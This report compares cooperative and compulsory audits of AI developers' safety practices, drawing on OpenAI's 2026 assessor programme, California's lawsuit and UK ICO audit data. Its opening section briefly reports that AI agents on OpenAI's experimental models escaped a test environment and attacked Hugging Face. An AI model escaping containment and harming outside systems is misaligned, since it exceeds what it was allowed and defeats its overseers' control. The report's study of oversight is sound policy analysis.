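# Cooperative and compulsory audits of AI developers' safety practices: which surfaces real failures?

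## What makes an audit cooperative or compulsory?

An audit of an AI developer is a structured examination of the company's practices by an outsider, who checks them against a standard or the company's own claims. Developers are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train advanced general-purpose AI models. In a cooperative audit, the company can refuse the auditor, limit the work or end it without legal penalty. In a compulsory audit, an authority can demand entry, documents or answers, and the company faces a penalty if it refuses.

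OpenAI faced both compulsory and cooperative scrutiny in the autumn of 2026. In July, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) running on its experimental models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Department of Justice announced a subpoena to the company (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, it announced a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI had knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The same day, OpenAI announced that four research groups it had chosen, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its internal models and safety features, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

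### What there is to audit

Most outside scrutiny of developers consists of model tests. An evaluator is an outside body that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety practices. In a model test, the evaluator gives the model questions or scenarios and analyses the responses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that some tests measure what the model can do, for instance in hacking or biology, and others look for bad behaviour such as lying.

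*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as a third party checking whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and judging its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

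They also explain how a sound test of one model can give a wrong picture of the company. A developer runs many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so testing only the flagship leaves the rest unexamined. The tested model also effectively changes when staff relax a filter or connect a new tool. Parts that are safe alone may be unsafe when chained together. Safeguards on the public service offer no protection if thieves can copy the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, from a poorly guarded server. The Hugging Face attack, for example, came from experimental models under test, so an examination of OpenAI's released products would not have covered it.

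Besides the models, an audit can cover the company's security, its internal use of its own models, its incident handling and its published safety policy. This policy, often called a safety framework, sets out how the company means to keep catastrophic risks acceptable. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of review of such a policy. A compliance review checks whether the company does what the policy promises, and an adequacy review checks whether following the policy would control the risk. A company with a weak policy can therefore still pass a compliance review. The evidence for either review includes organisation charts, internal reports, staff interviews, monitoring systems and code.

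Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, assessments focused on models and seldom covered safeguards, risk governance or safety culture.

### Six choices behind the two words

An audit's terms include whether the company can refuse it, who starts it, who picks and pays the auditor, what it covers, what the auditor can demand, who controls publication and what happens after a bad finding. Developers and authorities can settle each term separately.

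Whoever starts an audit chooses when it happens. A developer that invites evaluators usually does so just before a release, and Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. An authority can audit when it suspects a problem or on a date set by law.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides auditors into the developer's own staff, outsiders whom the developer selects or pays, and independent outsiders such as public agencies. An auditor can depend on a developer without being paid by it. According to NPR, METR takes no payment from AI companies but has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, asks that evaluators working inside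 a company have no other significant business with it and take no reward that depends on their findings. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools to companies.

An audit can be very limited in scope. In the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand, and they could not query the main model involved (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, said it got four business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after OpenAI had agreed to five. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary.

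Audits also differ in what the auditor can demand. OpenAI says it gives its new assessors model versions, source code, training data and discussions with the responsible engineers, as each evaluation requires, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Mother Jones reports that the company may withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and that it selects the staff Apollo may speak to. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to others. The restriction matters because documents alone can overwhelm an auditor. In Krywko's *Can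 independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that a million documents are as useless as none and that auditors primarily need people.

How much technical access an auditor needs depends on the task. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of a model's internals they could see. More queries and larger auditors helped more than deeper access in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Deeper access was decisive for catching a developer that had passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. These were simulations, mostly on toy models, but they matter for audits that depend on a company's consent, because an auditor who has to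 allow for dishonesty needs the deeper access that a dishonest company has most reason to refuse.

Evaluators and developers have fought hardest over publication terms. The Reuters article *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October 2026. Anthropic disputes that this describes all its discussions and says evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI says it does not seek approval over full texts but removes confidential information before publication.

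A voluntary review can lead to anything from a delayed release to no change, and Homewood and colleagues treat both as options open to the company. A court can order changes, and California is asking one to do so and to impose civil penalties.

### Four arrangements

Four combinations of these choices come up again and again. The table gives their typical terms, and individual laws and contracts depart from them.

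| | Invited outside review | Regulator's audit by consent | Mandated private audit | Compulsory inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The firm | The regulator or the firm, by agreement | A law or an order | The authority |
| Who picks and pays the auditor | The firm picks; the firm, a donor or the evaluator pays | The regulator sends its own staff | The firm picks and pays | The authority sends or appoints someone |
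| Who sets the scope | The firm and the auditor, by contract | The regulator and the firm | The law, with details left to the contract | The authority, within its legal powers |
| What the auditor can demand | Whatever the contract grants | Whatever the firm agrees to show | Whatever the law and the contract grant | Documents, entry or answers, with a penalty for refusal |
| Who controls publication | The contract decides, often with redaction | The regulator, often after consulting the firm | The law decides | The authority, within secrecy rules |
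| What follows a bad finding | Whatever the firm decides | Recommendations, sometimes enforcement later | A report to a regulator or the public | Orders, fines or a court case |

OpenAI's four assessors belong in the first column. The mandated private audit is harder to classify because the firm must undergo the audit but chooses the auditor. Audits of company accounts are the familiar example, and Homewood and colleagues mention another, the independent audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of certain online platforms.

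Real regimes also divide the work of a single audit. Stein and colleagues looked at nine high-risk industries, mainly in the United States, and asked who designs the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. In civil aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors.

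### Consent under threat

An audit that a firm accepts because the regulator would otherwise compel it is still cooperative until the regulator issues an order. The UK Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, audits organisations that agree to it and can also issue an assessment notice, which orders an organisation to submit to an audit. Before a notice is issued, a firm can refuse an audit without legal penalty. It can be penalised only for defying a later notice. But the firm may have agreed because the regulator has this power, so even many findings from such audits are weak evidence that cooperative audits would work where no such power exists.

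Scrutiny that a company accepts under political pressure is also cooperative. The Trump administration has a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models, which Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called "de facto licensing" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. OpenAI links its assessor programme to commitments it made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI executives signed in September 2026. A company may find it very hard to decline either, but neither is compulsory unless declining carries a legal penalty.

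Conversely, a compulsory demand can produce very little. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI had so far answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively, and no court has tested the state's claim.

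### What counts as a failure

A failure is a breach of law or of the firm's own commitments, a safeguard that does not work, or an incident the firm has not disclosed. A dangerous ability in a model is not in itself a failure. For example, a developer that discovers its model is good at hacking, and restricts it as its policy requires, has kept its commitment. An auditor's advice to write clearer documents is not a failure either, unless the firm had a duty to write them.

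Surfacing a failure means detecting it and making it known to someone who can act on it, such as a board, a regulator or the public. Correcting it is a separate step, and one can happen without the other. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in the UK and the US found safety problems before release and that developers then fixed them. The fix can come before any other outsider hears of the fault. The audits they propose also give the company time to fix faults before the results are published. This is good for safety, but it makes the company look better in the final report than it did to the auditor.

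An incident can also become public without a formal report. The Hugging Face attack became world news but did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, California's law on frontier developers. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from model behaviour outside an evaluation.

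### Why counts mislead

Comparing two kinds of audit by counting what each finds can mislead, because a developer that keeps no log of incidents has none to report. In the California case, the Attorney General cites at least 80 incidents, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 separately confirmed attacks.

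A count of findings is roughly a product:

findings reported = failures present × share detected × share reported

Only the last two terms describe the audit. Suppose two equally good auditors each detect half of the failures present and report all they detect. If one audits firms that have drawn complaints and have eight failures each, and the other audits volunteers with two each, the first will report four failures per firm and the second will report one. The gap comes from selection, the difference between organisations that come to be audited and those that do not. Compulsory inspectors often choose suspicious firms, and firms that invite auditors may be better run than the rest, so raw counts can make compulsory audits look more effective than they are. Raw counts can also overstate the effectiveness of cooperative audits, if volunteers show their auditors faults that they would never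 have told an inspector about.

Better evidence comes from having two auditors examine the same site. Both face the same failures, so a difference between their findings reflects the auditors and their powers. The comparison is weaker if the firm fixes problems between visits or if the auditors apply different standards.

Random assignment gets a similar result across many sites. A lottery decides which firms receive which kind of audit, so both groups contain similar proportions of well-run and badly run firms. The AI industry has too few firms for this. Homewood and colleagues counted only 12 companies with a published safety framework in May 2025. Evidence this strong has to come from other fields, but Stein and colleagues' survey of nine industries does not provide it. The survey describes who audits what and, as they acknowledge, does not measure how well the auditing works.

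Another way to check audits is to take failures that became known later, because a victim complained, an employee talked or a company collapsed, and see whether earlier auditors had caught them. Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, are the standard examples, and Brundage and colleagues cite them as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients for their income. This method uncovers misses that no audit report records, and unlike random assignment it can work with a handful of firms. However, it is skewed towards failures big enough to come out. It also requires careful attention to the dates of the audit and the failure, because staff at an AI developer change models and filters constantly, and an accurate conclusion can be out of date within days.

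## Why would consent change what an auditor finds?

A firm's right to refuse affects every stage of an audit, from which firms are audited to how the published report is worded. Some effects help auditors find failures, some hinder them, and several can do either, depending on the terms of the audit.

### Who takes part

A firm that knows it is hiding a serious failure has a reason to decline an audit, while a well-run firm has a reason to accept one. Brundage and colleagues warn that without audits the market for advanced AI is prone to adverse selection, because careless developers can make similar safety claims to careful ones while spending less on safety. Audits let customers tell the two apart, which rewards careful developers for taking part. That incentive also tends to fill a voluntary programme with firms that have fewer failures for an auditor to find.

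A company has less incentive to avoid an audit when it doesn't know about a failure. If its monitoring system has stopped working and nobody there has noticed, it has no reason to keep auditors out on that account. Voluntary audits should therefore be better at finding failures a company doesn't know about than failures it is hiding. Companies may also invite auditors when they are already under pressure, as OpenAI did. Only evidence about companies that actually volunteered can show how strong the selection effect is.

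An authority with compulsory powers can inspect firms that would have refused a voluntary audit, but it still needs enough inspectors to do the work. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reports that when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission once asked its senior managers what share of a nuclear plant's activities its inspectors watch or evaluate in a year, the answer was 5%. The inspectors do concentrate on the activities that matter most, such as maintenance of the emergency diesel generators.

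### What the auditor examines, and when

An invited auditor has to negotiate the scope of the audit with the developer. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a company's evaluations or safety claims, "where appropriate". An auditor who only checks a list of claims can miss a failure in an area the claims don't cover. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria and adjust the scope as issues emerge. The contracts are currently mostly confidential and specific to each job, so outsiders often can't tell whether a clean report reflects good practice or narrow terms.

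Legal powers give an auditor more access to an unwilling company, but an inspector can demand only what the law covers. California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, for example, left out the Hugging Face attack. A willing company can show an auditor things that no law mentions, such as what happens when an engineer objects to a launch date.

Consent usually brings notice, unless the company has agreed in advance to surprise checks. Notice gives the company time to collect records and free up engineers, which helps the auditor, but it also gives the company time to fix problems before the audit. Some failures are easier to fix than others. Engineers can switch a lapsed filter back on in an afternoon, but they can't honestly recreate six months of missing incident logs. If the repair lasts, the approaching audit has improved safety even though the auditor finds nothing, but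 if staff switch the filter off again afterwards, the clean result is misleading. Authorities often announce compulsory visits too, so whether to give notice is a separate choice from whether to use legal power. Researchers can measure the effect of notice by comparing announced and unannounced visits.

### Candour and technical help

Engineers who don't expect a fine to follow can tell an auditor which safeguard worries them and help reproduce a fault. Brundage and colleagues point to penetration testing, in which a company hires outsiders to break into its computer systems. The testers hunt for unexpected weaknesses and chain small ones together, and they work with the company to fix what they find. Testers can therefore use adversarial methods while cooperating with the company. But a company wants its security holes closed before a criminal finds them, and it has much less reason to help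 an auditor prove that it broke a public commitment.

Cooperation can also bring access that an outsider would struggle to use alone. In a June progress report for its supporters, METR (2026) says that broad analysis and deep access allowed it to bound the risk in a voluntary assessment of AI companies, without the caveats that earlier projects needed. Even if governments can demand such access, they may lack the staff to use it well. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep pace with the industry. An inspector without that expertise could obtain every document and still miss important evidence.

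Compulsion can also make a firm defensive, so that lawyers vet each answer, staff answer only the exact question, and managers put less in writing. Heyes (1994) cites extensive anecdotal evidence that firms in the United States and elsewhere found ways to make their activities harder for environmental inspectors to examine. Anecdotes show that firms sometimes respond this way, but not how often they do or how much inspectors miss as a result.

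A company can consent to an audit while its employees remain afraid to speak openly. An employee who believes that managers are hiding something may fear them more than the auditor. A legal duty to answer may help where the managers' consent does not, because the employer can't easily punish an employee for complying with it. Brundage and colleagues draw a similar lesson from aviation, where effective safety reporting requires structural independence and protection from retaliation. OpenAI's approved list makes such reporting harder, because an employee who is not on it has no way to speak privately with the assessors.

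### Future access and publication

An auditor who wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, even if the company pays nothing. According to a reader's comment under METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR acknowledged in a footnote that companies could leave the process silently at any time, that it had set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, and that it had held back unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. METR itself called the project an excellent step forward but asked for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and the public.

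Evaluators don't need a developer's consent to test a model that anyone can download. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its June 2025 evaluation of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese developers, as having had "no company involvement". But such a test covers only the model, not the company's internal safeguards or incident records.

A continuing relationship also helps an auditor learn how the company works and notice what has changed. For risks from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend), METR argues that periodic assessments of a company look much more promising than single assessments at a product's release. Legal power does not guarantee an auditor's independence either. Approval of aircraft designs is mandatory, yet Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about excessive self-certification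 and deference in aviation.

A company may show an auditor an embarrassing fault only if the auditor promises not to publish it. The promise lets the auditor find more but means everyone else learns less. One compromise is to let the company respond while keeping a record of the first assessment. METR (2026) did this by publishing both its original and its updated review of part of an Anthropic risk report, with an appendix on the differences. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* goes further, making maximum transparency the default for evaluators so that readers can judge the quality and limits of an evaluation.

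Publication can also change the behaviour of firms that nobody audited, which a confidential report can't do. OSHA, the US workplace safety inspectorate, issued press releases about violations at particular sites. In a draft study, Johnson (2014) compared cases just above and just below a cut-off (a regression discontinuity design) and found that a press release led to significantly higher compliance among similar workplaces when inspectors later visited them.

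### An invented example with 100 firms

Suppose 30 of 100 firms are hiding a serious failure and the other 70 are sound. A cooperative programme invites all 100, and 12 of the failing firms and 56 of the sound ones accept. The auditors detect 60% of those 12 failures, or 7.2, and the firms allow publication of half of the detected failures, or 3.6.

An authority instead inspects 30 firms at random. On average, nine of them are failing. The inspectors get less help than the invited auditors and detect only half of the failures, an average of 4.5, but they publish everything they find.

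Two changes to the assumptions reverse the ranking. If tips from employees or customers lead the authority to 15 failing firms in its 30 inspections, it finds 7.5 failures. If only three failing firms volunteer for the cooperative programme, its auditors find 1.8 failures and publish 0.9.

| | Firms audited | Failing firms among them | Failures found | Failures published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, 12 failing firms join | 68 | 12 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
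| Cooperative, 3 failing firms join | 59 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Compulsory, at random | 30 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Compulsory, guided by tips | 30 | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Which kind of audit does better depends partly on how many failing firms join the cooperative programme. In the original case, the programme finds more failures than random inspection but publishes fewer. If the detection and publication rates stay the same, it finds more if over a quarter of the failing firms join, but publishes more only if over half do.

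The number of audits also matters. The cooperative auditors visited 68 firms and the inspectors visited 30. If the authority could afford 68 random inspections, it would inspect about 20 failing firms and find 10.2 failures, far more than the cooperative audits found. The cooperative audits found more failures in the original comparison because they covered more firms. That may be a fair advantage if firms or donors will pay for voluntary audits and a legislature won't pay for inspectors.

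The value of the 3.6 unpublished findings depends on who hears of them. If a firm's managers did not know about a failure, they can repair it once the auditor tells them. But the firms in the example are hiding their failures, so a private report to their managers achieves little unless it also reaches the board or a regulator.

Refusal is also evidence of failure. In the original case, 18 of the 32 firms that declined the invitation are failing (56%), compared with 18% of those that accepted. An authority that inspected all 32 would find nine failures at its usual 50% detection rate, a better result than even the inspections guided by tips. But firms would soon learn that refusing leads to an inspection. Some failing firms would then accept the invitation and try to get through the audit, so refusal would be weaker evidence of failure.

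So the outcome depends on the number of audits as well as on the share of audited firms that are failing and the shares of failures detected and reported. The assumption about tips has some support from workplace safety. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* reports that the conditions OSHA found were, on average, more than five times as severe at sites the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had identified as problems as at sites the EPA had not chosen to inspect. Severity was measured by the size of OSHA's penalties, which reflect how likely and how serious the harm was.

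Averages across 100 firms can mislead when applied to an industry with only about a dozen developers, because the participation rate there depends on whether one or two particular companies let the auditor in.

### Estimating what auditors miss

The example assumes the detection rates. In practice nobody observes them, because auditors have no record of the failures they miss. Random inspectors in the example find failures at 15% of the firms they visit. They would also find failures at 15% if 60% of the firms were failing and the inspectors caught only a quarter of the failures. Buechel and Muehlheusser's *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* makes the general point that different levels of monitoring can produce identical detection figures from very different amounts of misbehaviour.

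Feinstein (1990), in *Detection Controlled Estimation*, developed a statistical method for separating how often violations occur from how often inspectors detect them. The method uses two equations and estimates them together. One predicts whether a firm commits a violation, using the firm's characteristics. The other predicts whether an inspector detects a violation that is there, using the inspector's characteristics. In the simplest version, an inspector either detects a violation or misses it entirely, and never reports one that doesn't exist. The probabilities are then:

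P(violation found) = P(violation) × P(detected, given a violation)

P(nothing found) = P(no violation) + P(violation) × P(missed, given a violation)

Comparing inspectors helps separate how often firms commit violations from how often inspectors detect them. Suppose one inspector finds violations at 30% of firms and a colleague finds them at 15% of very similar firms. If their manager doesn't send the first inspector to the worse firms, the colleague is probably missing half of what the first would catch. This comparison gives only the inspectors' relative detection rates. If there is good reason to believe the first inspector catches 90% of violations, then about 33% of the firms are in violation and the colleague catches 45% of violations. If the first inspector catches only 60%, half of the firms are in violation.

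Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, analyzed more than 1,000 inspections of American nuclear plants, allowing for violations that inspectors missed and for ones that persisted from one inspection to the next. The clearest results come from tax audits. In *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, Feinstein (1991) used US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits from 1982 and 1985 and allowed for examiners missing some of the evasion on a return. He estimated that the average examiner detected about half of it. Differences between examiners explained at least as much of the variation in recorded evasion as differences between taxpayers did.

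Feinstein estimated that the total income tax gap, the revenue lost to evasion, was $83.7 billion in 1987. The IRS had estimated $84.9 billion by a different method, based largely on examiners who rechecked returns with extra information. The close match is encouraging but limited evidence, because Feinstein re-estimated only evasion by individuals who had filed returns and used the IRS's figures for the rest. Oddly, the model also gave a lower detection rate for overstated deductions than for unreported income, although deductions leave a paper trail and should be easier to check. Feinstein urged caution about absolute detection rates, which are harder to estimate than differences between examiners.

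AI audits are too few and too varied for this method today. Feinstein could estimate individual detection rates for 43 examiners in each year, all of whom had handled at least 15 cases in the sample. But a smaller version is possible. He suggested giving outstanding examiners a set of reference cases and using their results to calibrate everyone else's. For AI developers, a strong evaluator with unusually deep access could re-examine some systems that others had already passed. The checks can also use different techniques. In *Testing efficacy with detection controlled estimation*, Bradford, Kleit and colleagues used the method to judge whether remote medical appointments could replace in-person visits.

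### When it pays a firm to report itself

Authorities can also learn of failures without finding them, if firms come forward. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when a self-interested offender would do so. In their basic model, an offender who confesses pays a reduced penalty *r*. One who stays silent faces a probability *p* of an examination, and a full penalty *s* if the examiner discovers the offence. The offender confesses only if

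*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

If the firm faces a full penalty of $10 million and a 20% chance of detection, it comes forward only when doing so costs no more than $2 million. With no chance of detection, any cost would keep it silent.

In this model, the authority does best by setting *r* equal to *p* × *s*. The expected penalty for an offence is then the same as it was without self-reporting, so deterrence is unchanged, but the authority no longer has to examine the firms that confess. A lower *r* would still produce confessions, but it would weaken deterrence. Firms that dislike risk also gain, because they exchange an uncertain large penalty for a certain smaller one.

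Kaplow and Shavell also allow for examiners who miss things, as inspectors do in the invented example. A failing firm in that example has a 30% chance of a random inspection, and inspectors detect half of the failures present, so its risk of being caught is 15%. With a $10 million penalty, it would report itself only if doing so cost $1.5 million or less. When tips guide the inspections, half of the failing firms get a visit, which raises the risk to 25% and the threshold to $2.5 million. Better inspections therefore also lead firms that inspectors never visit to report their own failures, and comparisons that count only inspectors' findings will miss this effect.

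A company that comes forward may lose customers and face private lawsuits as well as a fine, and a regulator can reduce only the fine. Kaplow and Shavell judged that reductions for people who confess were often modest in practice, even when those who stayed silent were far from certain to be punished. Some offenders also underestimate their chance of being caught, and others know that their circumstances make detection unlikely.

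The same calculation applies to a firm deciding whether to show an invited auditor something damaging. If nobody else is likely to discover it, the firm risks little by staying silent. This is why regulators who prefer persuasion usually keep penalties in reserve, in what scholars call an enforcement pyramid. But rewards and threats can only get a firm to disclose what it already knows. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a firm that uses a chemical without realising that the law regulates it as toxic. A reduced penalty won't persuade that firm to report a violation it doesn't know about, and an outside auditor, invited or not, may be the first to tell it that anything is wrong.

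## What have data protection regulators found with consent and under compulsion?

The same department of the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) carries out both cooperative and compulsory audits, so differences in what they find are less likely to come from differences between the auditors. In a statement about its compulsory audit of the Department for Education, the ICO (2020) said that it mainly conducts cooperative audits, which it calls "consensual".

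### Who accepted when the ICO had to ask

In 2011, the ICO could compel audits only of central government departments, and everyone else could refuse. According to the ICO's *Compulsory audit powers needed for local government* (2011), only 19% of the companies it had contacted accepted an audit. Six of 29 banks and building societies had agreed by then, as had two of 19 insurers. Christopher Graham, then the Information Commissioner, described his office as "powerless to get in there and find out what is really going on".

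Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Data Protection E-news* (2011) quotes Graham as saying that his office had written to organisations it considered high risk. The refusals therefore kept auditors out of organisations where the ICO particularly expected to find failures.

Public bodies were more willing than companies to accept audits. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO calls for more privacy audits* puts acceptance at 71% in the public sector and 19% in the private sector, and Privacy Laws & Business gives 30% for all 100 organisations contacted. Information Age instead describes the 71% and 19% as shares of organisations that had disclosed a data breach. But all three figures would fit a single group of 100 if 15 of 79 companies and 15 of 21 public bodies accepted.

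The gap does not show that public bodies were better run. Information Age counts 388 data breaches reported by the public sector in 2010–11, against 186 by the private sector. Public bodies may report more of their breaches, but many evidently accepted an audit despite a poor record. Within each sector, the organisations that accepted may still have been better run than those that refused. The ICO could not check this because it had no power to audit the companies that refused.

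### How the two audits work

Section 129 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* lets the ICO assess, with an organisation's consent, whether it follows good practice in handling personal data. The ICO must tell the organisation the results, but the section does not require it to publish them. Section 146 lets the ICO issue assessment notices, including to private companies.

The ICO (2023) describes its consensual audit procedure in a report on 16 audits of police forces and criminal justice agencies. It uses complaints, its own intelligence and known problems in the sector to decide which areas to examine, and agrees the final choice with the organisation. Each of these audits covered at most three areas. Auditors read the organisation's policies, then interview staff to see how the policies work in practice. They rate each area as giving high, reasonable, limited or very limited assurance of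 compliance, and rank their recommendations from urgent to low priority.

The organisation then accepts, partly accepts or rejects each recommendation and writes an action plan. The ICO checks progress, typically six to 12 months after the report. An organisation may reject the lower-priority recommendations, but the ICO warns that this could count against it if it later suffers a data breach.

Compulsory audits usually begin with a suspicion. According to the ICO's *Assessment Notice Audit Process Manual*, most cases come from staff who handle complaints or investigations, and these staff must supply evidence of high risk. A standard notice gives the organisation at least 28 days to prepare. An urgent one gives at least seven days, and the ICO can also act with less notice or none. The organisation can appeal to a tribunal.

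That right of appeal limits what the auditors can ask for. The manual tells them to include only requirements that the evidence of risk supports, because anything broader would strengthen an appeal. It also says the organisation can refuse access to documents or staff not covered by the notice and its terms of reference. The auditors must therefore decide much of what they need before they gain access, when they know least about the organisation.

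The manual also confirms that compulsion can make people guarded. It tells auditors to expect organisations to be "more protective and considered" in interviews and perhaps to bring note-takers or lawyers. The auditors' notes may become evidence before a tribunal. Auditors must not discuss the reasons for the audit with interviewees or say whether they think enforcement will follow.

A compulsory audit can still end in cooperation. Even if the auditors find serious breaches of the law, the ICO may let the organisation correct them voluntarily if it accepts every recommendation and shows that it is willing to act. The ICO then checks evidence for each correction and keeps the right to enforce if progress stalls. It considers enforcement when an organisation fundamentally disputes findings that the ICO remains confident in. An organisation that has broken the law therefore has a strong reason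 to agree with its auditors.

### What consensual audits found in one year

The ICO completed 71 audits in 2022–23 and made more than 1,500 recommendations, over 99% of which organisations accepted at least in part. The most common recommendations in consensual audits concerned records of personal data use, risk assessments, privacy notices, staff training and supplier contracts. The 71 audits include some under other laws, such as five under the Investigatory Powers Act, so the totals may not describe consensual audits alone.

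The ICO published 59 ratings from that year, each for one area of an organisation's work. Twelve were high, 33 reasonable, 12 limited and two very limited. These figures depend heavily on who took part. Health bodies, mainly Scottish health boards, received 26 of the ratings, including eight of the 12 high ratings and only one limited rating. Without the health bodies, the share of limited or very limited ratings rises from 24% to 39%. All four ratings of police forces were limited. British data protection would have looked much worse in a year with fewer health boards and more police forces, even if neither sector had changed.

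Private companies were also a small part of the programme. The ICO lists 11 private sector audits, mostly under its code for protecting children online, and one audit of a private insurance organisation. Some of the work with games companies led them to turn off risky features, such as chat and friends lists, by default for UK users under 18. That is a more direct benefit than a better policy document, although the ICO does not say how many companies made the change.

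Over 96% of the audited organisations said the audit had met their expectations, and over 73% of respondents to a later survey said it had improved their data protection culture. This could mean the audits were useful, gentle, or both. One organisation found a few of the recommendations "quite trivial" and wanted more say over which areas the ICO examined. Another said its main difficulty was the volume and depth of the work the auditors had asked for, which suggests that its audit was not gentle.

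### The police audits and their follow-ups

The ICO's audits of police and criminal justice agencies between October 2020 and March 2023 better show what audits by consent can uncover. The ICO made 1,075 recommendations in 16 audits, or about 67 per organisation. It classed 89 as urgent, meaning they addressed clear and immediate risks to legal compliance, and another 654 as high priority. The organisations rejected only 3% of all recommendations.

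Half of the 44 ratings were "limited", though none was "very limited". More than 90% of the organisations lacked a complete and adequate record of how they used personal data, although the law requires one. Some missed the legal deadline for answering people who asked to see their own data. Many did not check that their contractors were following the law.

Some of these findings are breaches of law, but most are missing or weak controls, which an organisation has less reason to conceal than a scandal. Some of these weaknesses also make other failures harder to find. For example, not all of the organisations had written procedures for reporting data breaches, and staff who do not recognise a breach will not report it to the ICO.

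The ICO's follow-ups show that accepting a recommendation is a poor sign that an organisation will carry it out. Organisations had not finished 55% of the urgent recommendations they had accepted, which the ICO considered a significant risk. For records management, they had completed only 48% of the agreed actions.

In its 2022–23 review, the ICO reported that organisations had completed or were still working on 96% of accepted recommendations by the time of the follow-up. This measure would also have counted the police's unfinished urgent work as a success.

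The follow-up evidence has other gaps. The ICO asked the police and justice agencies to assess their own progress, and requested documents only for urgent and high-priority recommendations. A document can prove that an organisation has written a procedure, but it is weaker evidence that officers follow it. The ICO also followed up only some of the 16 audits. Its report gives the number as nine in one place and seven in another, either because of an error or because the ICO counted them at different dates.

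### Audits of AI recruitment tools

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited companies that make AI tools for recruiters. Some of the tools searched databases for possible candidates, and others scored written applications or assessed people through games and interviews. The audits examined training data, testing, human review and safeguards against bias, so their subject is closer to AI developers' safety practices than police record-keeping is. They did not cover generative AI such as chatbots.

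The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) shows that audits organisations agree to can still find serious failures, including what looks like evasion. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, which could lead to discrimination. Some companies had collected information from millions of people's online profiles and used it for recruitment, usually without the candidates' knowledge. Others had tried to pass all legal responsibility to the recruiters, often through vague contracts that seemed deliberately broad.

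One company, which the ICO calls Organisation A, told the public that it kept candidates' profiles for one year. But it restarted the year whenever it added new information to a profile, so it kept most of its database indefinitely. The ICO found this by comparing the company's privacy notice with how its system worked.

The auditors also found that some safeguards against bias were unreliable. Many companies used the "four-fifths rule", under which a tool passes if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. But several companies guessed candidates' gender or ethnicity, often from their names, instead of asking. They often had no lawful basis for this, and generally could not show that the guesses were accurate enough.

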